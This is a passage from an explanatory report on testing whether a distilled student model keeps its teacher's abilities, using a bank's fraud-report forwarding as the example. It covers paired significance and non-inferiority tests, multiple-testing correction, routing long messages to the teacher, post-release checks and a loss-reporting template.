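| Reports buried in a long message | 80 | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| **Total** | **500** | **20** | **26** | **12** |

The student missed 5.2% of the reports (interval 3.6% to 7.5%), so it meets the 8% limit. It forwarded 170 of 2,000 ordinary messages, or 8.5% (interval 7.4% to 9.8%), which meets the 10% limit. However, its miss rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the teacher's.

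Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, test for a decline by looking only at cases where one model is right and the other wrong. Here there are 22 such cases; the teacher got 14 right and the student 8. If the models were equally good, each case would be like a coin toss, and the teacher would win 14 or more about 14% of the time. The test therefore finds no significant decline.

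This doesn't show that the student is as good as the teacher, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Singh makes this point about compressed models in general. To show that the student is good enough, the bank needs a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the student is worse by at least a margin $\Delta$ and checks whether the data rule this out. Let $b$ be the reports that only the teacher caught, $c$ those that only the student caught, and $n$ the total. The upper 95% bound on the student's loss is approximately

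$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

For the bank, this is 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 percentage points. The student passes if the margin is 3 points and fails if it is 2, so anyone who sets the margin after seeing the result can decide whether the student passes.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) states that its 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does better by fixing a margin in advance and giving three reasons for its size, including that no smaller difference would plausibly matter. The bank can base its margin on how many customers would be affected. At about 100 fraud reports a day, each percentage point is roughly one more customer a day whose report nobody reads.

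Small margins require many test reports. The models differ on 4.4% of reports, so the sample-size formula in the section on fidelity gives about 680 reports for a margin of 2 points if the models are equally good, and more than 4,000 if the student is 1.2 points worse. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin set in advance. In an archive of 1,398 older comparisons, 69% had too little data to show either equivalence within 2 points or a decline.

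### Testing many behaviours at once

The total in the bank's table hides a problem with long messages. Among these, the student missed 12 reports that the teacher caught, and caught one that the teacher missed. If the models were equally good on long messages, a split at least this bad for the student would occur 0.17% of the time.

The bank should still count the groups it searched before finding this one. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a student that is no worse than its teacher, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a result fails. The long-message result would remain significant even among 20 tests, because its p-value of 0.0017 is below the strictest threshold, 0.0025. Weaker results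 often lose significance after the correction. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, two of three results that supported non-inferiority had corrected p-values of 0.051 under one test and 0.041 under another.

The situation reverses when a student must pass every test, because each extra test makes it harder for a good student to get through. A good student with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests passes them all only about 1% of the time. Extra tests don't help a bad student, because one that breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, however many others it takes. The bank should therefore require formal proof only for the few behaviours that could cost customers money, and use the other tests to find cases for staff to read.

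### Tools for comparing versions

A bank that trains many students also has to keep track of them. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive display for this. Its main view is a tree in which each point is a model and each line is the operation, such as pruning, that produced one model from another. Developers can plot the models by size and accuracy, filter out those over a memory or time limit, and compare the predictions and internal layers of the rest. Boggust and colleagues tried it with eight compression experts, who had been using large spreadsheets or switching between copies of the same tool.

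*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a newer command-line tool that can block a release automatically. It runs CheckList-style tests, such as adding typos or capital letters, on the old and new versions and compares how often each passes. In a trial on a series of BERT-type models, the tool flagged 16 declines in 81 comparisons, and 11 were serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most and quantisation only one, though the trial included just one distilled model. The comparison covers only inputs that both versions classify correctly before the edit, so it would leave out every fraud report that the student misses in its original wording. The bank would have to count those separately.

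### A company's replacement decision

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a software company, chose a new model for a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint had to replace the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, because the provider was about to withdraw it. None of the candidates was a student of the old model, but the company faced the same kind of decision as the bank. The team first removed models that couldn't produce the required output format. It then compared the rest with the old model on correct answers, "I don't know" answers, speed and style, and chose among the remaining candidates by region, features and price.

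A language model graded the answers, and staff checked a sample. On the company's own test set, the grader accepted about 90% of the answers that staff considered right, but 38% of those they considered wrong. If these rates are the same for both models, the grader makes the models look more alike than they are, and one percentage point of measured difference corresponds to about 1.9 points of real difference. Casey and colleagues corrected for this and gave each result a 90% interval.

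Verint's written rule was to remove any model with a measurable drop in correctness. It also removed Nova Lite and Gemma 3, which had no measurable drop, because it couldn't confidently claim an improvement. Being stricter with uncertain results is reasonable, but the bank should decide beforehand whether they count as a pass. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system has to process files.

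### Sending some cases to the teacher

The bank can divide the work in the same way, because software can recognise a long message before either model reads it. If the teacher had handled the 80 reports in long messages and the student the other 420, they would have missed 8 + 7 = 15 reports in total, fewer than either model alone. The bank found this rule from these results, so it should confirm the rule on new reports and retest the whole system against both limits.

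Using the teacher only for long messages keeps most of the saving. Suppose the teacher costs $4 per thousand messages, the student costs $0.30, and 15% of messages are long. The combined cost per thousand is 0.85 × $0.30 + 0.15 × $4, or about $0.86, which is 79% less than using the teacher for everything.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a real case where such a rule would help. A student with under a billion parameters improved on every measure of summary quality, closing between 12% and 92% of the gap to its teacher. But its faithfulness to short source texts remained a concern, which the averages could not show. The length of a source text is easy to check in advance.

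Where no simple feature marks the difficult cases, the student can refer cases in which it has low confidence. The bank must choose a new confidence cut-off for the student. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, studied image classifiers set up to send the least confident 10% of cases to human review. In several settings, replacing a classifier with a smaller one of nearly equal accuracy and keeping the same cut-off changed 7% to 10% of the decisions about which cases to review. Kim also proves that such changes can occur even when the two models' top-1 predictions always agree. No cut-off catches confident mistakes, so if the student classifies a theft as a subscription dispute with high confidence, it will not refer the case.

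The vendor of a closed teacher may also retire it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. A bank that relies on such a teacher for difficult messages needs a tested substitute, and it should save the teacher's answers to its test cases before the teacher is retired.

### Checks after release

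Missed reports are harder to notice than needless referrals because they don't appear in the fraud team's queue. If the system misses 3 of the 100 reports in a day, they are among roughly 1,750 messages that nobody forwarded. Staff who read a random 200 of these each day would find a missed report about once every three days. They would find more by choosing messages to which the student gave a small but noticeable chance of fraud, and by tracing each later claim for a loss back to the customer's first message.

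The bank can also run the teacher alongside the student for the first few weeks and read the messages on which they differ. *The Model Migration Playbook* (2026), from the engineering blog tianpan.co, advises sampling such traffic by type of request, because a purely random sample contains few requests of the rare types.

When staff find a failure, they should turn it into a permanent test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* allows a team to retire such a test through a formal review, but never just to make a release pass. The bank also needs a quick way to switch back to the teacher. Each later student should meet the original limits and also stay within a set margin of its predecessor. If five replacements in a row each score 2 points lower than the last, the bank ends up 10 points below where it started.

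### The Distillation Loss Statement

Wang's reporting template, the Distillation Loss Statement, asks anyone who publishes a student to state what it lost, so that buyers don't have to rely on the retention assumption. It has eight items, completed here for the bank's retrained student:

| Item | Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What is the student for? | Answering customers' messages and forwarding fraud reports, except in long messages and messages in Polish |
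| Primary metric | Which score supports the claim of success? | Accuracy on everyday messages |
| Critical off-metric capabilities | What else matters here? | Catching fraud reports, keeping other messages out of the queue, never asking for a PIN |
| Preservation targets | Which signals or measures help to preserve these? | The teacher's probability for the tool-call token, and cases in the fraud team's queue |
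| Stress distributions | On which difficult cases did the bank test? | 500 fraud reports of three types, and messages that mention fraud without reporting it |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Where does the student differ, and what did nobody measure? | Missed 19 of 80 reports in long messages (teacher: 8); messages in Polish not properly tested |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Which differences are acceptable or deliberate, and why? | Can't write poems, which customers don't need; catches two plain reports that the teacher missed |
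| Deployment implication | What should users conclude? | The teacher must handle long messages and Polish; staff must check a sample of unforwarded messages |

No developer seems to have published a completed statement yet, and Wang gives only a template. Singh proposes a shorter standard for compressed models, consisting of a margin, a paired test, the share of answers that changed, the required sample size and the results for each question. The two complement each other because Wang's items identify the behaviours to examine and Singh's let readers check each measurement.

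### Objections to the statement

Some developers may reply that distillation is meant to lose some abilities, since a small model can't do everything a large one does. Wang accepts this and concludes that developers should name the losses that matter. This is convincing, because a buyer who knows that something is missing still can't guess that the model fails on fraud reports in long messages.

Low-risk uses need only the short statement that Wang suggests, although others may object that they need none. The short statement is enough as long as the use stays the same. The mail sorter would need a fuller one if the office began using it to pick out letters with legal deadlines.

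The work that testing requires is a more serious problem. Fraud reports make up about 5% of the bank's messages, so staff would have to read about 10,000 messages to collect 500 reports. Wang replies that the statement standardises only the questions and lets developers disclose what they didn't measure. That makes the statement easy to complete, but the tests still take as much work, and a developer could truthfully write "not measured" almost everywhere. Buyers will get useful evidence only if they insist on results for the behaviours they require.

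A closed teacher also prevents a full comparison, because outsiders can't see its internal workings or, often, its probabilities. Wang points out that they can still see its answers, refusals and tool calls, and can ask the same question several times. This is nearly enough for the bank, which mainly needs to know whether a case appears in the queue, but it would need labelled messages to check probabilities near the 1% cut-off.

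The last objection is that some of the student's differences from the teacher are improvements, and recent evidence supports it. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied students that outperformed their teachers during on-policy distillation and then lost some of the gain as training continued. On tasks that the teacher never solved, success fell from its peak by 27.4 percentage points for a Qwen student and by 22.1 for a Gemma student. A test that treated every difference from the teacher as a loss would count that decline as an improvement. Wang's four categories avoid this, but only if developers can't relabel a loss as intended after seeing it. The bank should list its intended corrections before testing and check each one against the right answers.
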